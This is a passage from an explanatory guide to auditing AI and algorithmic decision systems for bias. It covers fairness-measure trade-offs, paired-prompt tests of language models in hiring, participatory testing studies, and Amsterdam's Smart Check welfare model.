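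The two teams' audits offer some evidence on whether outsiders change what an audit finds. Both teams came from universities and had the company's cooperation. The first checked whether the company did what it claimed, on terms that ruled out some of the harder questions. The second chose its own questions, and its agreement with pymetrics allowed the company to remove confidential information but not to block the findings. Freedom to choose the unit of analysis probably mattered more than being an outsider. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the second team also had data from four years of real decisions, which no audit before release can have.

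### Missing data and other limits

In the data that Bommasani and colleagues used, 59.83% of applicants had no recorded race. pymetrics had told the earlier auditors that more than 75% of players completed its demographic survey, but employers could decide whether pymetrics asked for this information. Auditors who plan to rely on a survey should therefore check that every client will allow it.

The researchers think they undercounted adverse impact because they had to leave out positions with too few answers and couldn't count affected applicants who didn't state their race. That is probably right for the totals, but missing answers can raise or lower the result for a single job. Suppose the software recommends 30 of the 100 people in group B who stated their race, and 60 of another 100 in the group who didn't. The audit would calculate a selection rate of 30% for group B, when the true rate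 is 45%. If the rate for group A is 50%, including everyone in group B raises the impact ratio from 0.60 to 0.90. Auditors can repeat the calculation under favourable and unfavourable assumptions about the people who didn't answer and report the range.

Data can also be missing from the system's inputs. Some of pymetrics' applicants skipped games, and the company filled the gaps with the median value for all players. Wilson and colleagues found that the amount of missing data differed between groups, which could have distorted the scores. When they filled the gaps in other ways, the model they tested still met the four-fifths rule at all but the strictest cut-offs.

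Bommasani and colleagues also had no measure of who would have done a job well, so they can't say whether a gap reflected a real difference in suitability. Under US law, adverse impact can justify an investigation but doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. Many of the applicants lived outside the United States, where other rules apply. A vendor that screens people with games may not be typical of those that screen CVs.

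The records also let the researchers follow individuals from one employer to the next. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any, more than the researchers would expect if the decisions were independent. In a simulation, they ran 939 applicants through 495 models and found that at least 52 models would have recommended each applicant. People who never got a recommendation could therefore have received one elsewhere, but they would have had to apply very widely. An audit of one job can't detect this problem, because the problem depends on how many other employers use the same vendor.

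### Why fairness measures conflict

Choosing the right unit of analysis still leaves the choice of measure. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova sets out the equation behind the conflict between measures in the benefits office's test:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The true rate, p, is the share of a group that should be flagged. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct.

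The equation follows from counting. In a group of 100 people, the number of correct flags is 100 × p × (1 − FNR). Multiplying this by (1 − PPV)/PPV, the number of wrong flags per correct flag, gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the number of people who should not be flagged, 100 × (1 − p), gives the false positive rate.

In the benefits office's test, two thirds of the flags were correct in group A but only half in group B. Suppose the developers close this gap by removing five wrong flags from group B.

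| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who needed investigation | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Correct flags | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong flags | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Share of flags that are right | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Share of real cases missed | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| False positive rate | 14.3% | 11.8% | 5.9% |

A flag is now equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the system misses the same share of cases in each. But applicants with nothing wrong are more than twice as likely to be investigated in group A (14.3%) as in group B (5.9%). The gap in false positive rates has grown from 2.5 percentage points to 8.4, although nobody in group A is worse off than before. With true rates of 30% and 15%, no adjustment can remove this gap while keeping the other two measures equal, unless the system makes no wrong flags.

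Chouldechova uses the equation to explain ProPublica's 2016 results for COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. In those data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. If the tool's flags were equally reliable for both groups and it missed the same share of reoffenders in each, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the rate for White defendants.

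The equation is certain, but the figures that auditors enter as each group's true rate may be wrong, because checking one group more closely raises its recorded rate. A developer could then present the resulting gap as mathematically unavoidable, even though the office's own checks helped produce it. Auditors should accept this defence only if a random sample of cases from each group supports it.

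### Who should choose the measure

pymetrics chose its own measure of fairness, and its auditors agreed not to question the choice. That is convenient for a company, since it can pick a measure it expects to pass. The pymetrics measure did at least come from regulators. In many other settings no regulator has chosen one, and Amsterdam had to make the choice itself for Smart Check.

The auditor can explain which measures can be equal across groups at the same time, and the trade-offs of each. Caseworkers and claimants can say which error does more harm. An official who is accountable for the system should then decide, within the law, and the report should include any objection from claimants.

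Participants will find it easier to compare measures if the auditor gives numbers of people instead of rates. For example, the auditor could say that of every 1,000 applicants with nothing wrong in their files, the repaired system would investigate 143 in group A and 59 in group B. Like the pass mark, the measure should be settled before anyone sees the real results, so it is best to discuss it using invented figures.

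Claimants may disagree about which measure matters most. A parent in group A who has been through a needless investigation may care most about the false positive rate, while someone in group B may object more to flags that are less reliable for people like them. Consultation can't remove that conflict, but the auditors can publish all the measures and apply the pass mark to the one the office chose, so that people who would have preferred another can see how the system did on it.

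### Paired prompts for language models

A language model used to read applications or advise people may have no past decisions to compare. Auditors can adapt the correspondence study instead. They write a realistic prompt, make a copy that differs only in a detail such as the person's name, and compare the model's answers.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 language models in this way. They created four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real job advertisements, making 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a telephone interview.

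Only pairs with different answers reveal a preference. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, chose only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The difference of 510, divided by 24,024, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White candidates. McNemar's test checks whether such an uneven split could be chance:

(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Four pairs shared each advertisement, so their answers were not fully independent. To account for this, the researchers also recalculated the gap 2,000 times from random samples of whole advertisements, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

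Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, nine significantly favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results were no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction. An auditor who tested only for bias against Black applicants could have missed the bias that most of these models had. Applying the four-fifths rule probably wouldn't have revealed it either, because if a model selects 50% of one group and 47% of the other, the ratio is 0.94, which is above the rule's 0.8 threshold.

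The result also depends on what the auditors ask the model to do. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate a salary, suggest jobs and write a short recommendation. All five estimated higher salaries for the male versions on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The share of suggested jobs that were managerial differed only slightly, and the differences between racial groups were less consistent across models. Gao and colleagues found that most of the newer models preferred women when choosing whom to interview. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women by 2.12 points, while the DeepSeek model in the salary test, possibly a different version, estimated higher salaries for men.

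The salary gap was only partly a response to gender. Keita and colleagues had also given the male and female versions different descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When they used the same description for both on 300 résumés, the name, title and pronouns alone made a detectable difference in only some of the tests. In those tests, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. Auditors who change several details at once need a follow-up like this to know which ones affect the model's output.

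Realistic detail can also change the result. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompts contained realistic context. Gaps in interview rates then reached 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. The benefits office should therefore test its assistant with the standing instructions, forms and documents it will actually use. It should also send some prompts twice, because a model can answer the same question differently, and a gap between groups means little if it is no larger than that variation.

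Affected people can check whether the details signal what the auditors intend. Keita and colleagues gave each version affiliations meant to indicate the candidate's background, then asked four models to identify the group. The models recognised nearly all the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 48% of the Native American ones and 8% of the White ones. The researchers didn't have people validate the gendered descriptions. Before auditors run thousands of prompts, a few claimants from each group could spend an afternoon reviewing the names, dialects and affiliations and flag any that real applicants wouldn't use.

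## What practitioners and affected people find when they test a system

Auditors who compare rates between groups have to decide beforehand what to count, but caseworkers and claimants who test a system may notice something nobody thought to count. Suppose the benefits office wants to release an assistant that answers questions about claims, and invites twelve claimants and caseworkers to try a test version for an evening.

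### A testing session from start to finish

This timetable fills two and a half hours, the same length as the workshops in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, where 21 people examined a search engine.

| Stage | Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | 15 | Organisers explain what the assistant does; participants write down what they expect of a good answer |
| Free probing | 45 | Each person questions the assistant alone and reports problems |
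| Structured rating | 30 | Everyone rates the same 12 answers privately |
| Comparison | 20 | Participants compare answers to questions that differ in one detail |
| Discussion | 30 | The group returns to the answers that divided it most |
| Next steps | 10 | Organisers explain which reports they will turn into tests, and when participants will hear the results |

It helps if participants write down what they expect before they see the assistant, because afterwards they may judge it by whatever it does well. They may also need encouragement to draw on their own lives. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where ordinary users audit AI image generators. In an early trial with 11 people, most didn't use their personal experience until the researchers told them to. The benefits office could ask each claimant to start with a question they once had to ask the office.

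Free probing takes longer than organisers might expect. In the main WeAudit trial, 45 students spent 40 minutes looking for harmful images from Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator. On average, they took more than 12 minutes to submit a first report and tried about five sets of prompts per report. Examples of known problems helped them get started, and students who viewed more examples reported more problems per prompt. But students who relied heavily on the examples often submitted close variations of them, which is another reason to begin without hints. Organisers should also save the questions that got good answers, because ten complaints after 50 questions are more worrying than ten after 5,000.

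The report form can include questions about what the person saw, why it might do harm and to whom, and what a better answer would look like. The suggested answer often reveals what bothered the person, even though developers may never adopt it. One early WeAudit tester noticed that images of "poor people" all showed the same style of dress but couldn't explain why this seemed wrong.

In the structured rating, everyone judges the same answers on the same form. A team mostly from Google developed such a form for medical answers, with help from nine equity experts and five physicians. The form, which Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) present in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases in Large Language Models*, asks whether an answer is biased, how severely, and in which of these ways:

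- It is inaccurate for some groups.
- It leaves out some groups' experiences.
- It uses stereotypes.
- It ignores causes outside a person's control, such as having no clinic nearby.
- It accepts a prejudiced assumption in the question.
- It could lead to some people getting less help or information.

There is also an "other" box. Participants should fill in the form alone, since a confident first speaker can sway a room.

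Comparing outputs can reveal problems that aren't visible in a single output. A WeAudit student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until comparing them with the images for "Indian people", which were of much better quality. Of the students' 164 reports, 74% compared different prompts. But not every difference is unfair. When raters compared answers to a pair of questions, Pfohl and colleagues first asked them whether the ideal answers should differ. For example, a pregnant claimant may need different advice, but a claimant's foreign surname shouldn't change the advice.

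### Turning a complaint into a test

Suppose a deaf claimant reports that the assistant told her to phone the office. To make this a repeatable test, the auditor writes down the situation (a claimant mentions being deaf and asks how to report a change in income) and the required result (the assistant gives at least one way to contact the office without phoning). The claimant checks that both match what she meant.

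The auditor then writes 20 versions of the question and asks each one five times. If 38 of the 100 replies offer only a phone number, the fault is common. The auditor also asks the same questions without mentioning deafness. If about 40 of those replies offer only a phone number too, mentioning deafness probably has no effect on the replies, and the simplest fix may be to list every contact route for everyone. Developers can rerun the test after each change, but the auditor should keep some versions secret so that developers can't fix the assistant only for the questions they have seen.

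Pfohl and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale. They started with 121 answers that at least one of three physicians had flagged as biased. Over three rounds, they wrote 150 new questions aimed at the same weaknesses and read the model's answers after each round. They also had the model write thousands of variations. Raters generally found less bias in the answers to these machine-written questions, which suggests that writing questions by hand is worth the effort.

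### The same answers, rated by three groups

The same study provides some of the best evidence on whether involving outsiders changes a test's results, because different kinds of people rated the same answers using the same form. It collected 17,099 ratings, mainly of Med-PaLM 2, a Google model for medical questions. That model is long out of date, so the results are useful for understanding raters rather than current AI.

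All three groups rated answers to a set of 240 questions, of which 140 were ordinary medical questions and 100 came from a collection written to provoke bias. The table shows how often they reported bias, first as a share of individual ratings and then by majority vote on each answer.

| Raters | People | Ratings that reported bias | Answers a majority called biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 11 | 7.8% | 1.7% |
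| Health equity experts | 9 | 22.0% | 8.0% |
| Members of the public | 262 | 42.9% | 21.0% |

Health equity experts reported nearly three times as much bias as physicians in this table, but the difference disappears on other questions. Across seven sets of questions designed to expose bias, physicians reported it in 14.1% of ratings and the experts in 12.6%. On 1,061 ordinary health questions, physicians reported more bias than the experts, who reported it in 3.0%. An auditor who used only one of these sets could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which group to invite.

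The two groups sometimes noticed different things. On questions about health disparities in the United States, the experts more often objected that an answer was inaccurate for some populations or left out their experiences.

Among members of the public, reports of bias varied most with age. People aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68.3% of their ratings, compared with 21.7% for people aged 65 and over. Black participants reported it in 58.6% and White participants in 37.1%, a difference that remained significant after the researchers accounted for age and gender. Women and men didn't differ significantly. Because a panel from the youngest group could report bias about three times as often as a panel from the oldest, an audit report should state the participants' ages.

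Members of the public also rarely agreed on which answers were biased. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, they scored 0.024, physicians 0.090 and the experts 0.121. Pfohl and colleagues point out that low agreement doesn't necessarily mean people rated carelessly, because they bring different knowledge to the task. Still, low agreement makes it hard to tell which of the public's many flags point to a real fault.

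Experts can miss faults too. The researchers had five physicians and five health equity experts rate answers to each of nine questions about known racial misconceptions in medicine. Med-PaLM 2 repeated a false belief about differences in skin thickness between Black and White patients, and only one physician and one health equity expert flagged it. Most raters also accepted answers that recommended an outdated method of estimating kidney function that adjusts for race.

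### Finding new problems

Advocates of outside testing mostly promise that it will find problems nobody else has noticed. *Whose Knowledge Counts* provides some of the more convincing examples. In four one-hour workshops, 22 educators from Hawai'i's public schools discussed the AI tools they used and examined output from ChatGPT and Gemini. One had asked ChatGPT to organise traditional Hawaiian stories for the school year and noticed that it had mixed up two stories about Maui. Others pointed out Hawaiian phrases that no one would use in a letter. One group said the children in generated pictures of a classroom all seemed to be Polynesian, and a teacher in another workshop put the share of white pupils at around 30%.

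A general auditor who doesn't know Hawaiian would almost certainly have missed the language errors. These errors matter in these schools, where pupils must learn the stories and some classes take place entirely in Hawaiian. But nobody gave the same output to a general auditor for comparison. The teachers had also volunteered for a workshop on AI, so they may have been unusually interested in its faults.

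Testers without such specific knowledge often look for well-known problems. When the WeAudit students labelled their reports with the groups affected, 69% of the labels were for race or gender. No report combined income with age, or education with disability. But some students deliberately searched for neglected topics once the website showed them what others had covered, including one who chose disability.

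*Beyond Bias Detection* measured how well people recognise which groups are at risk. Participants from an online panel each read descriptions of up to three of 13 public-sector systems. The paper mostly gives the number of participants as 110, but it also reports 130 responses. Participants named at least one group that the researchers expected in 81.5% of their answers, but on average they found only about half of the expected groups. They usually recognised risks to racial minorities and people of foreign origin. When the researchers expected parents to be at risk, participants named them only 29% of the time. This gap is worrying because Rotterdam's fraud model used the number of children.

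However, the scoring measures only agreement with the researchers. It counts any group missing from their list as a mistake, so a participant who noticed a real risk that the researchers had overlooked would have lost marks.

The search-engine workshops used a better check, in which the organisers planted a fault. The researchers took a biography of someone unconnected with the painkiller Tylenol and added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to its title and summary. This moved the biography from 17th place into the top five results for Tylenol. Participants at first accepted the results as genuine and became suspicious only after facilitators repeatedly asked them to look more closely.

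They had just compared a crude keyword search with a much better AI-based one, which may have led them to trust the second. They still noticed that the "famous doctors" it found were mostly men, so they were still somewhat critical of its results. The planted fault was manipulation rather than bias, but a fluent assistant could escape scrutiny in the same way. The benefits office could warn participants about this by showing them a confident wrong answer during the briefing.

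### Judging severity differently

Outsiders may also disagree with developers about which problems matter, even when both know about the same ones. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* isolates this effect, because its participants judged only cases that the researchers had already found. The researchers gave AI agents different races, genders or political views and had them make everyday decisions, such as whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. They found 506 situations in which the agents' choices differed between groups. They then selected 306 of these and showed them in pairs to 500 American adults, who made 8,010 choices about which case in a pair more urgently needed review.

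Participants prioritized situations that affect many people or involve high stakes, and those in which every agent with the same identity made the same choice. The size of the gap between groups mattered less to them. An auditor who ranks findings by impact ratio alone may therefore direct developers to gaps the public considers minor.

The public's ranking also has a weakness, because people who share a stereotype may see no reason to investigate it. In one case, female agents were more likely than male agents to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this portrayed women as too fearful, but another found it realistic. The participants came from a general online panel, and a panel drawn from the groups portrayed might have objected to different cases.

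In the study of public-sector systems, participants rated an error in detecting immigration fraud as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, compared with 3.20 for an error in managing renewable energy. Their ratings rose with the researchers' estimates of severity, but only by 0.14 points for each step on a five-point scale. Age, gender, income, education and minority status made no significant difference. Age mattered a great deal in the medical study, but participants there had to spot bias in an answer, which is a different task from rating the risk of a described system.

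The same study reports that noticing a risk didn't reliably make it a priority for design. Participants often named veterans and parents as being at risk but less often chose them as the group developers should focus on. The pattern was reversed for people on low incomes. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. The questions also differed, because participants could name several groups at risk but had to choose one as most important, so not choosing a group doesn't mean they overlooked it. Asking both questions still makes sense, because otherwise developers will set the priorities alone.

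Developers can prioritize problems that attract publicity. When Deng and colleagues showed the WeAudit reports to industry practitioners, several said they would use other users' surprise to help decide what to fix first. One explained that a surprising problem was likely to attract attention on social media. Developers could then leave a familiar harm unfixed for a long time, even if it affects more people.

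### Objecting to the purpose

Some of what outsiders say isn't about a system's errors at all. Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Queering the Audits*, describe a 90-minute workshop for 16 queer participants at an AI conference. Four groups each examined the description of a hypothetical system:

- a therapy chatbot for queer young people;
- a free chatbot that shows advertisements based on what users confide in it;
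- software that removes sexually explicit images from social media;
- a project that pays workers to label hateful content for training AI.

In all four cases, participants traced harms to how developers had defined the problem and collected the data. The group that examined image removal asked who had defined "sexually explicit" and whose norms the definition followed. Comparing error rates would have taken that definition as given. The group that examined advertising worried that people who mention gambling problems would see promotions for casinos. Improving the system's accuracy could make that harm worse.

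The group that examined the therapy chatbot thought it might still be worth having for young people who can't safely see a therapist.

The organisers had invited such objections by suggesting questions such as "Who decided this problem needs solving?" on their worksheet. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that the shared format may explain why the groups reached similar conclusions. They also say that without a comparison they can't prove that a technical audit would have missed these harms. All the participants worked in AI or related policy, so people without that background might have raised other concerns.

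Participants in the other workshops raised milder objections. The teachers in Hawai'i wanted help deciding whether a lesson plan suited their class, or whether to use AI for it at all, and rarely talked about improving the companies' models. In the search workshops, the researchers offered filters and an automatic setting that balanced the results. One participant compared these to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier". Participants wanted to know where the articles came from and wanted a way to report bad results.

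A report form that only has space for faulty answers will not capture any of this. The benefits office could add a question about whether it should use the assistant for this task, and send the replies to the person assigned to handle objections in the audit's scope.

### Other explanations for the differences

Before crediting findings to outsiders' knowledge, an auditor should ask whether other people would have found the same things under the same conditions. The seven studies differ greatly in how much evidence they provide on this.

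| Study | Who took part | What they examined | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfohl and colleagues | Physicians, health equity experts, public | A company's model that was not publicly available | Three groups, same answers |
| Deng and colleagues (WeAudit) | 45 students | A released image generator | None |
| *Whose Knowledge Counts* | 22 educators | Output from released chatbots | None |
| *All Eyes on the Ranker* | 21 people, many of them students | A search engine built for the study | A planted fault |
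| *Beyond Bias Detection* | Online panel | Descriptions of 13 systems | The researchers' own judgments |
| Pranav and colleagues | 16 queer people with AI backgrounds | Descriptions of 4 hypothetical systems | None |
| *A Crowd-Audited Atlas* | Online panel of 500 | Gaps the researchers had found in simulated decisions | Statistical measures |

Only the medical study examined a company's own model before it was publicly available, and that model was not meant for a particular hospital or group of patients. None of the studies followed an outsider's complaint through to a change in the release.

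Another possible explanation is that more people find more problems, whoever they are. That doesn't explain the gap between physicians and health equity experts on the mixed questions, because three people from each group rated each answer. But there were only nine experts, and individual totals across the study ranged from 39 to 2,783 ratings, so one or two people who flagged answers readily could have moved the figures. In the WeAudit trial, 45 people searched, and nobody knows how many of the same problems 45 of the company's own employees would have found.

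Physicians and health equity experts both spent a little over a minute on a typical answer, so time doesn't explain the difference between the two groups. Members of the public typically took 13 minutes for three answers, or more than four minutes each, so some of their extra reports may reflect a closer reading.

Better questions clearly affect how much bias raters report. Pfohl and colleagues' raters reported much more bias with the new form than raters in an earlier study had with a single question about demographic bias, although the comparison isn't exact because the earlier raters also had to judge other qualities of each answer. A company could probably get part of the benefit by giving its usual testers a better form. But equity experts helped write the new form, so outsiders may have had their largest influence before anyone rated an answer. Guidance can also steer people's thinking.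 Participants in *Beyond Bias Detection* first saw the reasoning of a fictional social worker called Eric, who cared about housing and jobs, and this may have encouraged them to think about inequality.

Finally, one group may be more willing than others to report doubtful answers. An auditor can check this by mixing answers known to be faulty with answers known to be sound. For example, staff and two groups of claimants could each judge 20 faulty answers and 20 sound ones.

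| Group | Faulty answers flagged | Sound answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Claimants, group 1 | 16 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Claimants, group 2 | 16 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

Both groups of claimants caught twice as many faults as the staff. But group 1 also flagged nearly half of the sound answers, so it caught more faults mostly because it had a lower threshold for reporting. Group 2 was better at telling faulty answers from sound ones. The check works for errors that someone can verify, such as a wrong deadline for refugees, but not for questions of taste or values.

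In the medical study, a lower threshold for reporting bias can't fully explain the health equity experts' results, because they reported less bias than physicians on ordinary questions. It remains a serious possibility for members of the public, who rated only the mixed set. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that these raters may have erred on the side of reporting bias when judging an answer required expertise they lacked.

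A fair trial would give outsiders and the usual testers the same system, instructions and hours, with equal numbers in each group. Reviewers who didn't know which group had written each report would then count the distinct problems they could confirm. None of the seven studies did this. The benefits office could try a small version with eight claimants, eight caseworkers and eight employees from another department. Eight people per group would be too few to settle the general question, but the office would learn which problems in its own system only the claimants had found.

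It seems very likely that people with specific knowledge find problems others would miss, as the Hawaiian language errors suggest. It is less clear that a general panel of the public does. There is fairly good evidence that people rank problems differently than a statistical measure does. People also readily raise objections to a system's purpose when organisers ask for them, but an expert might raise many of the same objections if asked.

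### Disagreement among participants

A majority vote can hide a small group's objections, as in the earlier example of a chatbot's reply. In the medical study, majority voting reduced the rate of bias reported by health equity experts from 22.0% to 8.0%. Calling an answer biased after a single flag can produce false alarms. If ten people each independently have a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a sound answer, the chance that at least one of them flags it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. It is therefore better to treat a single flag as a reason to review the answer again.

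What happens next depends on why people disagree.

| Cause of the disagreement | Example | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| The report is unclear | Other people can't tell what the writer objects to | Ask the writer to explain, then show it to the others again |
| A fact is in dispute | Whether the assistant gave the right deadline | Check the rules |
| Some people know more | Only some teachers recognise a traditional object | Give more weight to those who know it, and record why |
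| People weigh the harm differently | A warning about fraud reassures some claimants and insults others | Report each view with its reasons, and try alternatives |

Deng and colleagues asked 84 online workers to check the WeAudit reports. On average, about 80% of the checkers understood why the writer found an image harmful. When checkers did not understand, the most common cause was unclear writing. In a few cases, all the researchers understood the harm but most of the checkers did not. The researchers suspect that these writers belonged to minorities with few members among the checkers. An auditor who discarded every report without majority support would have missed these reports.

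The teachers in Hawai'i disagreed partly because they knew different things. The researchers showed them an inaccurate AI-generated picture of an *'ohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth. Teachers in one workshop had never heard of the object. A Native Hawaiian teacher in another said that new arrivals from the mainland would use such output "without thinking twice". Averaging the two workshops' opinions would make little sense, because only one workshop could judge the picture.

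They also disagreed about a maths puzzle in which children pick pineapples near Honolulu. Most found it offensive because pineapple plantations played a part in the colonisation of Hawai'i, but some saw no bias in it. An average score of "slightly offensive" would describe almost nobody's opinion and omit the history behind the objection. Teachers suggested replacing the pineapples with taro, a plant their pupils know well. Developers can make a change like this without settling the disagreement, because it takes very little effort and nobody loses by it.

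A change that helps some people can make the system worse for others. Suppose the benefits office's assistant ends every reply with a warning that false statements are a crime. Some claimants feel accused, while others are glad of the reminder because a friend once got into trouble over an honest mistake. The auditor could try a version that gives the warning once, just before someone submits a claim, and ask both groups to rate it. If they still disagree, the official who decides should see each group's reasons as well as how many people hold each view.

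If an audit gives more weight to people with relevant knowledge, someone has to decide who has it. *Whose Knowledge Counts* proposes that newcomers flag possible problems and more experienced members of the community review them. But the teachers disagreed about who should run such a system. Those in one workshop favoured state education officials, those in another wanted no government involvement, and those in a third preferred to leave it to each school. If an organiser simply appoints the experts, that choice may determine the result. It is safer to let participants say what they know about a topic before they see the answers, and to publish the ratings both with and without the extra weight.

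Members of the same group will also disagree with one another. If three disabled claimants object to an answer and two don't, the report should give both numbers and their reasons. Participants should see any passage that quotes them before it goes to the office, in case a caseworker could recognise them from a distinctive phrase.

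## Trial under working conditions and the decision to release

After the measurements and the hands-on sessions, the benefits office still doesn't know how its system will perform on current applications, or what caseworkers will do with the system's flags. Finding out takes up to five more steps.

1. Run a shadow test on recent applications and have experts check the results.
2. Run a live trial under written conditions for stopping.
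3. Repair the faults that either test reveals.
4. Retest the repaired system on applications that played no part in the repair.
5. Have a named official release the system, send it back or end the project, and give reasons in writing.

Amsterdam took Smart Check, its model for screening welfare applications, through a version of these steps in 2022 and 2023. Outsiders can follow the process in unusual detail because the city disclosed its code and several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so reporters sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls this arrangement a first, as far as the newsroom knows. The reporters had to place some trust in the officials, and the city could not exactly reproduce all of its own earlier results.

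### What Smart Check was for

Until 2007, Amsterdam sent someone to the home of every welfare applicant. By 2019, when work on Smart Check began, a caseworker read each application and passed suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators could request bank records, summon the applicant or visit unannounced, and the applicant might wait longer for money. A city policy adviser told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing.

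Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first sorting. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection by catching mistakes before those people received money they would have to repay.

The developers chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets people see how each input affects the score. The final version had 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender and nationality, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

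### The Participation Council says stop

In autumn 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. Its members wanted to know whether the system would help or hurt them. They objected to inputs such as year of birth, because treating age as a sign of fraud seemed discriminatory to them. The city then removed age and other inputs that might introduce bias, and reduced the number of inputs overall.

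The council remained unconvinced after two more meetings, and in March 2022 it advised the city to stop the experiment, arguing that it affected citizens' fundamental rights. According to openresearch.amsterdam, which gives the city's account of the project, members also objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control. The council called the use of so much personal data disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

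To see why that percentage matters, suppose a system screens 1,000 applications, 3% of which are fraudulent. It catches 80% of the fraudulent ones and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

| | Fraudulent | Not fraudulent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 97 | 121 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 873 | 879 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Of the 121 flags, 97 (about 80%) are wrong, even though the system looks fairly accurate. This is because there are so many honest applicants that a small share of them outnumbers the people committing fraud. Making the system equally fair to women and men, or to Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, would only change which 97 people are wrongly flagged.

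The example makes Smart Check look somewhat worse than it was, because the tool was meant to flag any application worth investigating, including those with honest mistakes. If 7% of applications needed investigation, the same error rates would give 56 correct flags and 93 wrong ones. Most flags would still be wrong, but the caseworkers' record was little better.

The council stopped taking part after the city went ahead, so it was no longer involved in May 2022, when the city's analysts ran the model and found heavy bias. Paul de Koning, who later managed the live trial, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the idea. He may be right, but without the council, no organised group of recipients was involved when the city repaired the model.

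### The shadow test

The analysts ran the model on applications submitted between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city called this a pre-pilot. It differed from a shadow test only in using applications up to a year old instead of current ones.

The model was 30% more likely to wrongly select people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly select people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly select men than women. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model.

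| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three measures. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong, so someone who cared only about how reliable the flags were could have called the model biased against Dutch people.

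The percentages imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones in the test data counted as worth investigating. In ordinary practice, caseworkers flagged about 7% of beneficiaries. The table is therefore useful for comparing the groups, but not for predicting how many people the model would flag in an ordinary month.

The city also measured bias among its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers were biased too, but in a different direction, being more likely to wrongly flag women than men and Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Overall, the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers it was meant to replace.

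The benefits office could improve on this test by also giving investigators a random sample of applications that the system didn't flag. Amsterdam's investigators re-examined only flagged applications, so the city had to rely on caseworkers' earlier judgments to decide which of the others were sound. Mixing flagged and unflagged files without marking them would also help, because an investigator who knows that the system flagged a file may look harder for a fault.

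### Why the city chose the false positive share

Amsterdam decided to equalise the false positive share, which is the proportion of everyone in a group who is wrongly flagged. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so every group should bear the same burden. They thought the false discovery rate reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

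This choice is reasonable for a group as a whole, but it can be unfair to individuals in it. Suppose the repaired model had wrongly flagged 14 of every 100 applicants in both groups. If the groups otherwise stayed as they were in the table, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong would have had a 35% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one. Fewer of the non-Dutch applicants had nothing wrong, so the same number of wrong flags per 100 applicants would have fallen on fewer people.

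### Repairing the model by reweighting

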